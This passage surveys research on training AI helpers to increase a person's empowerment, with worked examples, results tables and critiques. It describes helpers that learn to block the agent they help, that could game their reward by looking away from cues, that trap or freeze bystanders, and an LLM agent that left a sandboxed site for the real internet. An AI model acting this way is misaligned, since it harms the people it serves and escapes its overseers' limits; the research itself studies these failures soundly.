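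r = (φ − φ′)·ψ ≈ log( P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ).

The term P(s⁺) cancels, and the leftover constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

Suppose a person tries a door half the time, and trying it leads to the garden 80% of the time. If they don't try it, they never reach the garden. An observer who doesn't know whether they tried the door gives the garden a probability of 40%, while one who knows they tried it gives 80%. When the person reaches the garden, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. When they try the door and don't get through, the reward is −1.58 bits, because that outcome is less likely for someone who tried the door than it is overall. The average reward over all cases equals the mutual information between action and outcome, 0.61 bits. If the door is jammed, the action makes no difference and the reward is always 0.

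The helper repeatedly acts with the person, updates the networks with the new recordings, and improves its policy by reinforcement learning. The helper learned less well, particularly in complicated environments, when Myers and colleagues left its action out of the networks. A helper that considered only the immediate reward also did much worse than one with γ = 0.9.

This removes the need for a simulator, but the helper must observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues name as a main limitation. A game records every key press, but a household robot would have to work out from a camera whether someone was reaching for a cup or just stretching. The helper must also learn by trial and error with the person, who has to put up with poor help until it improves.

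*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses a similar loop for an agent's own empowerment. A classifier learns to recognise which skill the agent is using, and the agent gets a reward when the classifier identifies it correctly. The paper proves that alternating between training the classifier and improving the agent raises a lower bound on what it calls potential empowerment. A helper's task is harder because it is trying to make another agent's actions more effective.

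### From empowerment to average reward

A helper could raise a person's effective empowerment without the person getting any more of what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that is meant to connect the two. It makes the following assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational with reliability β, and chooses well or badly given what the helper really does.
- Goals are spread evenly. Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely, and the rewards average zero.
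- With unlimited time, the person can reach any state.
- The horizon is long, meaning that γ is close to 1.

If ℰ is the helper's objective and J is the reward the person collects, averaged over all these goals, the theorem states that

√ℰ ≤ (β/e) J,

where e is 2.718 and the logarithms are natural. The person's average reward is therefore at least (e/β)√ℰ. With β = 5 and ℰ = 0.25, for example, J would be at least 0.27 on a scale where the maximum is 1.

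The first step of the proof is that, over a long enough horizon, one action has no direct effect on where the person ends up. The action is still evidence about their goal, which affects where they spend their time, so ℰ can't be more than the information their actions carry about their goal. The second step puts an upper limit on this information. If someone chooses among k actions with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of their choice is at least log k − (β/e)². Their choices can be far from random only if some actions are worth much more than others. From this, Myers and colleagues conclude that a person whose actions reveal a lot about their goal must be collecting reward.

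The locked room doesn't fit this argument, because the first choice there permanently affects the person's position. The theorem's inequality can also fail when the person chooses badly. In the unlocked rooms, a person with β = 0.1 chooses almost at random, and so gains almost nothing from their actions even though those actions make a difference. At γ = 0.9, ℰ is about 0.05 in natural units, so the left side is 0.22, but the right side can't exceed 0.037.

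The paper states the theorem only for larger γ, but a longer horizon doesn't clearly solve the problem. The paper shrinks the rewards as the horizon grows, to keep the total between 0 and 1. Each choice then matters less to the person, so with a fixed β they choose even more randomly. In the two-room example, the right side of the inequality falls faster than the left. The theorem probably needs a further condition on how well the person chooses.

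The theorem also assumes that the person knows how the helper affects their actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider an interface rewired so that pursuing any goal leads to the outcome of a different one. The person never gets what they want, but an observer can still tell from the outcome which goal they had, so the mutual information between goal and outcome stays the same. The person in Myers and colleagues' theorem would work out the new wiring and press different buttons, but a real user might take a long time to do so. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the opposite direction, showing that the ability to attain many goals guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. They find that empowerment doesn't guarantee the ability to attain goals.

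*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves a more recent theorem about a single agent in an environment small enough to describe in a table. The agent's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well it can adapt, without more training, to a reward it didn't know in advance. Counting states gives a result that depends on cell size, but the theorem's assumption about rewards avoids this. If a designer splits each state into two halves, the variance of each half's reward doubles, so the two halves together contribute the same spread of average rewards as the original state did. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that helps another.

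### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues first tested their helper in Du and colleagues' grid, where blocks get in a simulated person's way. The original version had two blocks, and they added versions with five, seven and ten. With two blocks, their helper learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' helper but ended up about equally good. With more blocks, it collected clearly more reward, while Du and colleagues' helper did worse than one that acted at random. Two other baselines, one that inferred the person's goal and one that inferred their reward function, also did well only in the easiest version.

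The second test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward, with the standard error for the new method.

| Kitchen | Learned effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
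| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Learned effective empowerment beat the random helper by 21%, 40% and 32%. These are real improvements, but over a weak baseline. The other methods rarely did better than random, and in Cramped Room both hindered the agent they were meant to help. The table includes no shared-reward baseline or helper trained on choice, so it doesn't show how close the new helper came to the best possible help, or whether entropic choice would have worked as well.

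In one example from Coordination Ring, the person puts an onion into an empty pot, and the helper adds another to the same pot even though a different pot is nearly full. The helper's reward favours this choice because filling the pot that the person started increases the effect of the person's action. A helper rewarded for finishing a dish as soon as possible might have filled the nearly full pot instead.

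Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people. They also assumed the helper and the person observe the same things, and mentioned a risk of reward hacking if the helper can restrict its own observations.

### A coding assistant that stops early

Language models that suggest code as programmers type can be annoying when their suggestions are long. The first line may be right, but the rest makes a wrong assumption about what the programmer wants, and the programmer has to delete it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

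Their method is simpler than contrastive learning and needs no interaction at all. It starts with a collection of finished programs, picks a random point in each, and takes the text that followed as the right continuation. It then has to decide how much of that text the assistant should learn to write. A language model reads the program up to the chosen point and gives a probability for each following token (a word or piece of a word). The method multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest continuation for which

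−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η,

where η is a threshold that the designer sets. This is the same as keeping the probability of the whole continuation above 2^(−η).

At η = 0.32, that minimum probability is 80%. Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 60%. The running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. Nobody needs to label suggestions as good or bad, because the assistant learns from text that the programmer wrote and would presumably have accepted.

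In the experiments, though, a language model wrote that text. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, each with one solution attempted by Google's Gemma-3-27B-it. They kept both correct and incorrect solutions. The probabilities came from the assistant model before training, which was given the code but not the problem.

Gemma also simulated the programmer in the main test, on 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. In each of up to 50 turns, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to 10 tokens of its own. In a second version, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the training programs and simulated the programmer. The baselines were untrained assistants, with or without a length limit, and assistants trained on the same programs with continuations of fixed or random length. The table gives the share of problems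 where the final program passed every test, with standard errors of about 1 to 2 percentage points.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained with the threshold | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.2% | 17.0% |
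| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The threshold did best in all six comparisons, and with Gemma and the Llama assistant it more than doubled the pass rate of the strongest baseline. The smallest difference, 21.8% against 19.8%, could easily be chance. The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* claims an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the gains over such baselines in the detailed results range from 31% to 191%, so they can't average 192%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits this figure.

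The results don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show whether the assistants help at all or whether the best one just does the least damage. The programmer couldn't change earlier code, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin a program. It also couldn't write more than 500 tokens itself, which gives an assistant some value just for adding text.

### Eighteen programmers

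Ellis and colleagues also compared two assistants in a double-blind study with 18 people. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with the threshold, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each participant got one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks around a grid with lava squares, and worked on it alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant for 15 minutes.

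| Measure | Trained with the threshold | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Rated more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 people out of 18. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in relevance could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The reported p-value for the acceptance rate, 0.0002, is about what results from treating all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. They came from only 18 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

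People clearly liked the quieter assistant, but it may not have helped them more. Multiplying the number of suggestions by the acceptance rate gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with about 21 for the untrained assistant, whose suggestions were nearly twice as long. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved the problem more often or faster. Everyone had also already spent 25 minutes on the same problem, so they probably knew roughly what they wanted to write, which is when long wrong suggestions are most irritating.

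The untrained assistant is also a weak comparison. Testing against a model trained on the same programs with random stopping points would have shown whether people liked the assistant because of the threshold or just because it had some training.

### Empowerment or predictability

Ellis and colleagues justify the threshold by writing the effective empowerment of a programmer who is about to type a token as

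I(token; future text | text so far) = H(token | text so far) − H(token | future text, text so far).

The second entropy can't be negative, so empowerment is at most the first, which measures how unpredictable the token is. If the token is easy to predict, the programmer gives up little empowerment by letting the assistant type it. This part of the argument is sound.

An unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. If the future text includes the token itself, as it does when nobody deletes anything, anyone who reads the finished program knows which token the programmer chose. The second entropy is then 0, and empowerment equals unpredictability. A choice between two variable names counts as much as a choice between two algorithms if both choices are equally hard to predict. This is the same quantity as Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice, the entropy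 of an agent's next action, and it likewise doesn't measure consequences.

The method uses the surprise, −log₂ P, of the one token that appears in the text, rather than that entropy. Suppose the model is 99% sure of the next token, but the programmer writes a different one that had a 1% chance. The entropy is only about 0.08 bits, but the surprise is 6.6 bits, so the continuation ends there. Stopping is probably right here because the programmer wanted something unusual, not because the situation offered many options.

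Predictability also depends on the model making the predictions. The model that set the stopping points was not given the problem. With the problem, it could have predicted much more of the program, including some of the decisions that the method is supposed to leave to people. A more capable model would also predict more. If a model could predict the whole program, an assistant trained with it would learn to write all of it.

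The threshold in the user study was also far looser than in the simulation. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4, which lets the probability of a continuation fall to 1/16, or about 6%. In the example with four tokens, the assistant would learn to write all four and keep going. It's hard to call a continuation obvious if the model gave it a probability of only 6%, even if each token in it was fairly likely.

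The training rule measures predictability, and its connection to empowerment is an interpretation. It doesn't estimate what the programmer can do after accepting a suggestion, or compare that with what they could have done without it. The 2026 summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the method well, as training on text that the assistant "is confident every human would write". The experiments support this as a way to build a less annoying assistant, but they give little evidence about what would happen if an assistant maximised a programmer's empowerment.

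### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Empowerment can be estimated more directly in text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much control language model agents have over their surroundings. Its method, EELMA, turns descriptions of states and actions into lists of numbers and estimates effective empowerment by contrastive learning, much as Myers and colleagues do. But it measures an agent's own empowerment and doesn't train agents to help others.

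Tests of EELMA used a grid with movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, both small enough to estimate effective empowerment directly. When positions were described in varied natural language, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, while the direct method's errors rose to 0.30 and 0.44 bits. The direct method probably treats two descriptions of the same position as different states.

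In WebArena, a benchmark where agents use copies of real websites, agents with more empowerment tended to complete more tasks in three of the four areas tested, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. When the results were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but this was still higher than the correlations for measures of variety, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16. This is some evidence that empowerment is a better sign of ability than variety is.

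Estimated empowerment was also higher when an agent gained access to more of its environment. Song and colleagues changed a shopping site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative average is an approximation error, but the difference was clear.

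The failures matter more for anyone who wants to use such an estimate as a reward. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B did badly on a copy of the discussion site Reddit but had high estimated empowerment, because in 40% of its attempts it left the copy for the real internet, where it had plenty of control but none that helped with the task. In a customer-service test where the agents solved only 3 to 7% of tasks, the smallest models had the highest estimated empowerment. They made many different invalid requests and got a different error message for each one, so their actions did determine what they saw next. A helper trained to increase a person's effective empowerment could similarly get a high reward for an interface in which every wrong click produces a different error.

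## When the reward makes the helper obstruct the agent it should help

A helper can earn a high reward while obstructing the other agent. On small grids, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that whether this happened depended on the look-ahead horizon and the helper's discount factor. The helper opened doors at some values but shut the other agent out of the place it was trying to reach at others.

### The door and the dead end

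The first test is the door grid with the switch. In the second, the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only has to avoid blocking the corridor. A helper that never does anything fails the first test and passes the second, so neither test would be very informative alone.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, each with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, and ran every setup ten times. The ten runs of each setup always ended the same way, so the differences between setups weren't due to chance. With a short horizon, the helper never opened the door when γ was 0.1 and blocked the corridor when γ was 0.7. With a long horizon and γ = 0.7, it passed both tests. Joint training gave the same outcomes, so the helper can block the corridor even when its partner can still adapt.

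The first failure occurs mostly because the reward is delayed. Suppose the horizon is 1, and it takes five steps for the helper to reach the switch and the other agent to reach the door. From then on, the open door adds one cell to the count at every step. Discounted to the start, this gain is worth 0.7⁵/0.3, or 0.56 cells, at γ = 0.7, but only about 0.00001 cells at γ = 0.1. A perfect planner would still go to the switch if no alternative were worth more. But the count also varies between 3 and 5 as the other agent walks between a corner and the middle of its room, and a helper that learns by trial and error is unlikely to detect such a small gain among those changes.

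### Why blocking pays

Patience solves the door problem but can make the helper block a corridor, as a made-up layout shows. A 3 by 3 room has a dead-end corridor, three cells long, leading off the middle of one side, with the apple in the last cell. Agents can step in four directions or stay put, and two agents can't share a cell. The helped agent is in the room, right in front of the corridor. The helper can stand in the corridor's first cell, which keeps the other agent in the room, or in a far corner of the room, which lets it through.

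The table counts the cells that the helped agent can reach within n steps while the helper stays where it is.

| Horizon n | Held at the room's edge | At the tip of the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 or more | 9 | 11 |

At short horizons, an agent at the tip has few options because the room is too far away to reach. At long horizons it can get back to the room, so the corridor adds to its options. Of the 12 cells in total, a helper in the corridor's first cell cuts off all three corridor cells and leaves 9, while a helper in the corner blocks only its own cell and leaves 11.

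The discount factor matters because the helped agent's options rise before they fall. With n = 1, it has 5 next cells while it stands in front of the open corridor, one more than if the helper were blocking it. It then has 3 in each of the next two cells and 2 at the tip. If it stays at the tip, letting it through is worth

5 + 3γ + 3γ² + 2γ³/(1 − γ),

and blocking is worth 4/(1 − γ). An impatient helper cares mainly about the 5 and leaves the corridor open. A patient one gives more weight to the 2s and blocks it. The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.45, which lies between the two values in the experiment. The same calculation for all six settings gives these totals:

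| Horizon | Discount factor | Value of blocking | Value of letting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 |

Blocking the agent earns the helper more reward only when a short horizon is combined with a high discount factor, as in the experiment. A helper with a short horizon might have passed both tests with a discount factor somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7, but the range that works would probably be narrow and different on every grid.

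*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a single agent in a 16 by 16 grid with two rooms joined by a door. The door and the middle of each room got high values, while cells with few reachable next states got low ones. That agent also had a reward for reaching a goal, which could make up for low values along the way. A helper trained only on choice has no such reward to offset a low count, even in the cell with the apple.

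### How long is long enough

A longer horizon is the obvious remedy for blocking and the only one tried in the two grid tests. It worked there, but the grids were small.

A horizon that worked in the room of nine cells can still make the helper block the corridor if the room is replaced with a hall too large for the agent to cross in n steps. An agent held at the wall in front of the corridor can then reach (n + 1)² cells. An agent at the tip spends three steps getting out, so it can reach only 3 + (n − 2)². With n = 12, that is 169 cells compared with 103. At γ = 0.7, blocking is worth 563 and letting the agent through about 453, so the helper blocks. Taking logarithms, as empowerment does on a grid like this, narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. In effect, a horizon is long only if the agent could leave the dead end and then reach most of the space outside.

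Making the horizon very long causes a different problem. In the small layout, once n is 6 or more, the helped agent can reach 11 cells from anywhere as long as the helper stays in the corner. The helper then gets the same reward whether the other agent is close to its goal or far from it. Suppose a door opens a two-step shortcut to a place that is otherwise ten steps away. Opening it adds cells to the count when n = 5 but may add none when n = 12, because the agent could have got there anyway, even though saving eight steps would matter to a person carrying something heavy.

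A designer therefore needs a horizon longer than the path out of any dead end but shorter than the detours the helper should spare the agent. In a real building, there may be no such horizon. Adding up rewards for several horizons might help, since the short ones would give credit for shortcuts and the long ones would discourage blocking, but the designer would then have to choose weights.

In their estimate, Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the helper stays put for n steps, which happens to discourage it from blocking the corridor. A helper that steps into the corridor for a moment loses as much reward for that step as if it were going to stand there for all twelve. If the estimate allowed for the helper stepping aside, the helper would lose less reward by standing in the corridor.

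### Assistance via Empowerment on the same grids

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method, Assistance via Empowerment, on the two grids. With this method, the helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the corridor free at horizons of 1 and 2, so it passed both tests only at a horizon of 2.

In the corridor, this is the opposite of the result with choice, where a longer horizon stopped the helper from blocking. It is also unexpected in theory, because empowerment on a deterministic grid rises with the number of reachable states, so it should also be higher with a free corridor once the horizon is long enough. The difference may therefore come from how the method estimates empowerment.

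One possible cause is that random actions rarely lead out of a dead end. In the small layout, an agent at the tip can reach 10 cells in five steps, but three of them require five correct moves in a row, so a random rollout reaches each of those three with a probability of only one or two in 3,125. Du and colleagues used 1,000 random rollouts per state on their own grid. Here, that many would find about 8 of the 10 cells on average, fewer than the 9 that an agent held in the room can reach. A sufficiently patient helper would then block the corridor even though the exact counts favor leaving it open. More rollouts, or a search through all reachable cells, would remove this error.

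Sampling doesn't explain why the corridor was free at horizons of 1 and 2, where an exact count would favour blocking if the helper is patient. Those helpers may never have found a reason to go near it, so a free corridor doesn't show that a helper values the other agent's access.

The comparison is weak evidence that choice is easier to use, because Du and colleagues' method worked almost every time on their own grids, and choice also failed at some of the horizons tried here. Both methods need a horizon that suits the layout, and a designer who doesn't know the other agent's goal has no obvious way to check whether the horizon is right.

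### Rewarded indifference

A longer horizon can't fix immediate choice, which depends only on the agent's next action. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses as evenly among five equally excellent actions as among five equally useless ones, because only the differences in value between actions affect its choice. The entropy is 2.32 bits in both cases, so a helper rewarded for that entropy has no reason to prefer giving the agent the excellent actions.

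The helper can also increase its reward either by improving the agent's worse options or by making the best one worse. Suppose one of five actions is worth 1 and the others are worth 0.5, with β = 5. The entropy is 1.30 bits. Raising one of the weaker actions to 1 increases it to 1.56 bits, while lowering the best action to 0.5 increases it to 2.32 bits. The helper gains about four times as much from worsening the best option as from an equally large improvement to one of the others. Worsening the best option may also be easier, since blocking one path usually takes less work than clearing another.

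These consequences follow from the formula, but they didn't show up as obstruction in foraging or tag. The problem should be worst when the agent has one good opportunity and several mediocre alternatives, for example when it is walking towards the only shop still open.

Entropic choice has a milder version of the problem. If the helped agent is back in front of the corridor and steps towards the apple 97% of the time, the entropy of its position one step later is 0.23 bits. If the helper blocks the corridor and the agent then has no preference among its five actions, the entropy rises to 1.92 bits. A horizon of three steps doesn't remove the incentive to block, because an agent that is just as likely to move towards the apple at each step is at the tip after three steps in about 92% of cases. With twelve steps, the agent has time to take the apple and wander off, so its position is harder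 to predict and the incentive to block it weakens.

Discrete choice doesn't penalise determination in this way, but it is much harder to estimate from observation.

### When the task ends

The corridor calculation assumed that the agent stays around after taking the apple. Many tasks end when somebody completes them, and the helper then stops receiving reward.

If the game in the small layout ends at the apple, a helper with n = 12 that lets the agent through collects a reward of 11 per step for four steps and then nothing. At γ = 0.7 this is worth 27.9, compared with 30 for blocking the corridor as long as the game lasts. So the one combination in the experiment that passed both tests would fail here. A more patient helper would have even more reason to block, since at γ = 0.9 the totals are 37.8 for letting the agent through and 90 for blocking.

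The designer can fix this case by continuing to reward the helper after the game ends. If the helper keeps getting 11 per step, letting the agent through is again worth 36.7. But the designer would have to decide how many options to count for a finished game. They would also have to exclude bad endings, because if a robot got the full reward after any ending, its reward might be just as high when the person gives up as when they succeed.

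Du and colleagues ran into the same conflict when their copilot hovered instead of landing. Reducing the weight on empowerment fixed this, but the copilot also received an external reward for landing, and these methods are meant to work without external rewards.

### Commitments

People also give up options on purpose, and a helper that gave more weight to the future would stop obstructing some of these choices. A student who locks their phone in a timed box has fewer options for the next three hours, but has more overall if passing an exam opens up a course of study a month later. A helper with a time step of one hour and γ = 0.9 would multiply those later options by about 10⁻³³, effectively ignoring them. With γ = 0.999, it would multiply them by about a half and might leave the box alone. It would also need to predict the student's life a month ahead, and the grid experiments give no evidence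 that it could.

In other cases the person never gets the options back and doesn't want them. Someone who gives away most of their savings, or moves to a remote village to live quietly, can reach fewer states at every later time. A helper rewarded for increasing the person's choice would not favor these decisions at any horizon, so it would have a reason to delay the transfer or lose the train ticket. Rewarding empowerment has the same problem, because the person is giving up control as well as variety.

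A helper could avoid some of this interference by treating a person's decision to give up an option as evidence of what they want. If someone deliberately locks a door behind them, they probably prefer it locked. But this is a form of goal inference, so it brings back the errors that the choice reward was supposed to avoid. A limited version might still be worthwhile, because the helper would only need to know that it should leave the door locked, not why the person locked it.

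### Agents that don't avoid danger

In the first version of their paper, from 2021, Franzmeyer and colleagues state that the helped agent has to act at least roughly rationally. If it doesn't, a helper that gives it more options can put it in danger.

Suppose a toddler behind a stair gate can reach 20 places with the gate closed and 30 with it open, but the open gate adds a 1% chance per step of a fall that leaves only 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, opening the gate is worth about 98 to the helper and keeping it closed about 67, so the helper opens it. At γ = 0.99, opening it is worth about 1,557 and keeping it closed 2,000, so the helper keeps it closed. A helper that gives enough weight to future rewards can therefore learn to protect an agent that doesn't protect itself, as long as the danger reduces that agent's options.

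The helper would need to watch several falls to learn this by trial and error, because the choice reward contains no information about falls except what the helper has observed. A simulator would help, and so would an instruction from the designer to leave the gate alone.

If the corridor had ended in a trap instead of an apple, the short-horizon helper would have been right to block the way. A trap that permanently reduced the agent's options would eventually lower the helper's count of them. But a trap that only wasted the agent's time might not, and a long-horizon helper would then let the agent walk into it.

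### Constraining the helper

Franzmeyer and colleagues propose constraining the helper to prevent harmful behaviour, but they don't report testing this. The helper can't make up for breaking a constraint by doing well elsewhere, as it could with a lower reward.

A natural rule would forbid the helper from blocking access to any state that the other agent could reach if the helper stayed out of the way. This would stop the helper from standing in the corridor. It would also protect an agent whose only goal is a state that the helper would otherwise block.

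Taken literally, though, the rule is impossible to follow on the small grid, because the other agent can never enter the cell where the helper is standing. Exempting the helper's own cell wouldn't solve this, because the helper could then stand on the apple. A better rule would compare what the other agent can reach over a longer period and allow the helper to occupy a cell only briefly. But even this rule would need exceptions for a helper that has to stay on a switch.

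The rule would also prevent some good trades. In the earlier example with 20 equally likely goals, a helper that may never close a state would have to leave the chance of success at 50% when it could be raised to 70%. Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad it would be to close the wrong state. Reversible closures are less worrying, so a designer might let the helper shut a door that the person can reopen but forbid it to lock one.

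Constraints seem most useful against harms the designer can name in advance, such as blocking an exit. They are less useful against unforeseen obstruction, which is the kind a poorly chosen horizon tends to produce.

### A helper that looks away

In all the failures so far, the helper changes what the other agent can do. A helper might also raise its reward by changing what that agent observes. Myers and colleagues mention this as a possible problem, not as something that happened in their experiments.

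A helper could raise its estimate of a person's effective empowerment by looking away from something that predicts the person's actions, without changing anything for the person. For example, a person might always take whichever of two doors has a light above it, where which door is lit changes at random. If the helper sees the light, it can predict the person's action perfectly, so the action gives no further information about where the person will end up, and effective empowerment is 0. If the helper turns its camera away from the light, the person seems to choose at random. The action then accounts for which room they enter, and the estimate rises to 1 bit.

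The choice measures have the same weakness when the helper estimates them from its own observations. If the helper can't see a person's reasons for acting, the person looks less predictable, so the helper estimates that they have more choice. The helper doesn't have to exploit this on purpose, because training that rewards high estimates will favour any habit that leads to them, including standing where the view is poor.

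Conditioning on the helper's actions, which improved Myers and colleagues' results, doesn't solve this problem. If the helper always looks away, its action is the same every time, so knowing that action reveals nothing about the light.

A better protection would be to calculate the reward from sensors the helper can't move or cover. This is easy in a simulation, because the program can read the full state, but a household robot's camera is usually attached to the robot, so the robot can move it. The designer could add fixed cameras or penalise the robot for losing sight of things, but either would help only with what the designer had thought to observe.

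## What happens to bystanders

The failures so far all hurt the agent that the helper was supposed to help. A helper can also do that job well but harm a third agent, whose interests aren't included in the helper's reward. Yang and colleagues call this third agent the bystander. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, with the unintended effect that the rest of the team finds it harder to meet.

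### Measuring the loss

Yang and colleagues measure the harm in effective empowerment, the control an agent has under its own policy. Let I_B(s; π) be the bystander's effective empowerment over the next few steps from state s, when the helper follows policy π. The bystander's discounted total is

J_B(π) = E[I_B(S₀; π) + γI_B(S₁; π) + γ²I_B(S₂; π) + …].

Bystander disempowerment compares the trained helper's policy π with that of a reference helper, π₀:

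D_B = J_B(π₀) − J_B(π).

The trained helper disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the bystander has 3 bits of empowerment at every step with the reference helper, for a discounted total of 30. If the trained helper blocks the bystander's way after the first step and leaves it with 1 bit from then on, the total is 3 + 9 = 12, so D_B is 30 − 12 = 18.

A bystander can lose control even if nothing blocks its way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise. For example, a bystander who sets a thermostat to hot or cold, each half the time, has 1 bit of control over the room. If a helper gives somebody else a remote control, and half the time that person resets the thermostat to hot or cold at random, the room matches the bystander's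 choice only 75% of the time, which leaves 0.19 bits. Yang and colleagues prefer empowerment to a count of possible states because the count would miss this loss, since the room can still be hot or cold.

### When helping one agent costs another

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this harm occurs. Write V_B(s; π₀) for the bystander's discounted total from state s on with the reference helper, and Q_B(s, a; π) for its total if the helper takes action a in s and then follows the trained policy. V_U and Q_U are the same quantities for the helped agent. Action a is a tradeoff action if

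Q_U(s, a; π) − V_U(s; π₀) ≥ δ_U and V_B(s; π₀) − Q_B(s, a; π) ≥ δ_B,

where δ_U and δ_B are both positive. In words, the helped agent gains at least δ_U and the bystander loses at least δ_B.

Let η be the discounted number of extra tradeoff actions that the trained helper takes, compared with what the reference helper would do in the same states. If everything else the trained helper does raises the bystander's total by at most ε, the theorem states that

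η × δ_B > ε implies D_B > 0.

For example, five extra tradeoff actions that each cost the bystander at least 0.5 bits outweigh gains of up to 2 bits elsewhere.

As stated, though, the theorem can count the same loss several times, because the loss from an action includes the effects of everything the trained helper does afterwards. Suppose a helper opens a door, which gives the bystander 2 bits once. It then pushes a box along a corridor for ten steps and leaves the box where it helps the other agent but takes 1 bit from the bystander. The reference helper never opens the door, and at any point in the corridor it would leave the box somewhere harmless. Each of the ten steps then counts as a tradeoff action with a loss of 1 bit. Without discounting, the losses add up to 10 bits, against a gain of 2, so the theorem implies that the bystander is worse off when it is actually 1 bit better off.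 Measuring each action's loss as if the reference helper took over straight afterwards fixes this, because only the last step then counts.

Even with this fix, the theorem amounts to little more than the fact that the bystander loses out if its losses exceed its gains. A designer can't use it to predict harm without first working out what the trained helper will do. It does suggest looking for harm at bottlenecks that the helper can open or close.

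### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues tested helpers in Disempower-Grid, a collection of small grid worlds with a helped agent, a bystander and a helper. The helped agent and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal cell, which then reappears somewhere else. The game is not zero-sum. Walls and boxes get in the two agents' way. The helper can move the boxes but doesn't know either agent's goal. The researchers first trained the helped agent and the bystander alongside a helper that acted at random. They then froze both policies and trained the helper to raise the helped agent's effective empowerment.

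The helper was given four different sets of abilities, each illustrated by a hand-designed layout. Each layout has a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time, and the helped agent starts trapped in a corner.

In one layout, the helper can walk around and push or pull any box next to it. It frees the helped agent by pushing a box to the right, which traps the bystander in the hallway. It could pull the box back later but never does, since its reward doesn't depend on the bystander. According to Yang and colleagues, the helped agent would have gained just as much if the helper had simply stepped aside.

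A helper that can push boxes but not pull them may do damage it can't undo. One such helper gave the helped agent less empowerment than the first helper did but harmed the bystander about as much, so restricting what a helper can do isn't a reliable safeguard.

The third helper has no body and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring free cell. Although it can't block anyone itself, the boxes it moves can, and the bystander again lost empowerment.

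The fourth assistant can also freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this more often as training went on, although its only reward was the helped agent's empowerment. Yang and colleagues measure empowerment over three steps, so a bystander that has just been frozen has none.

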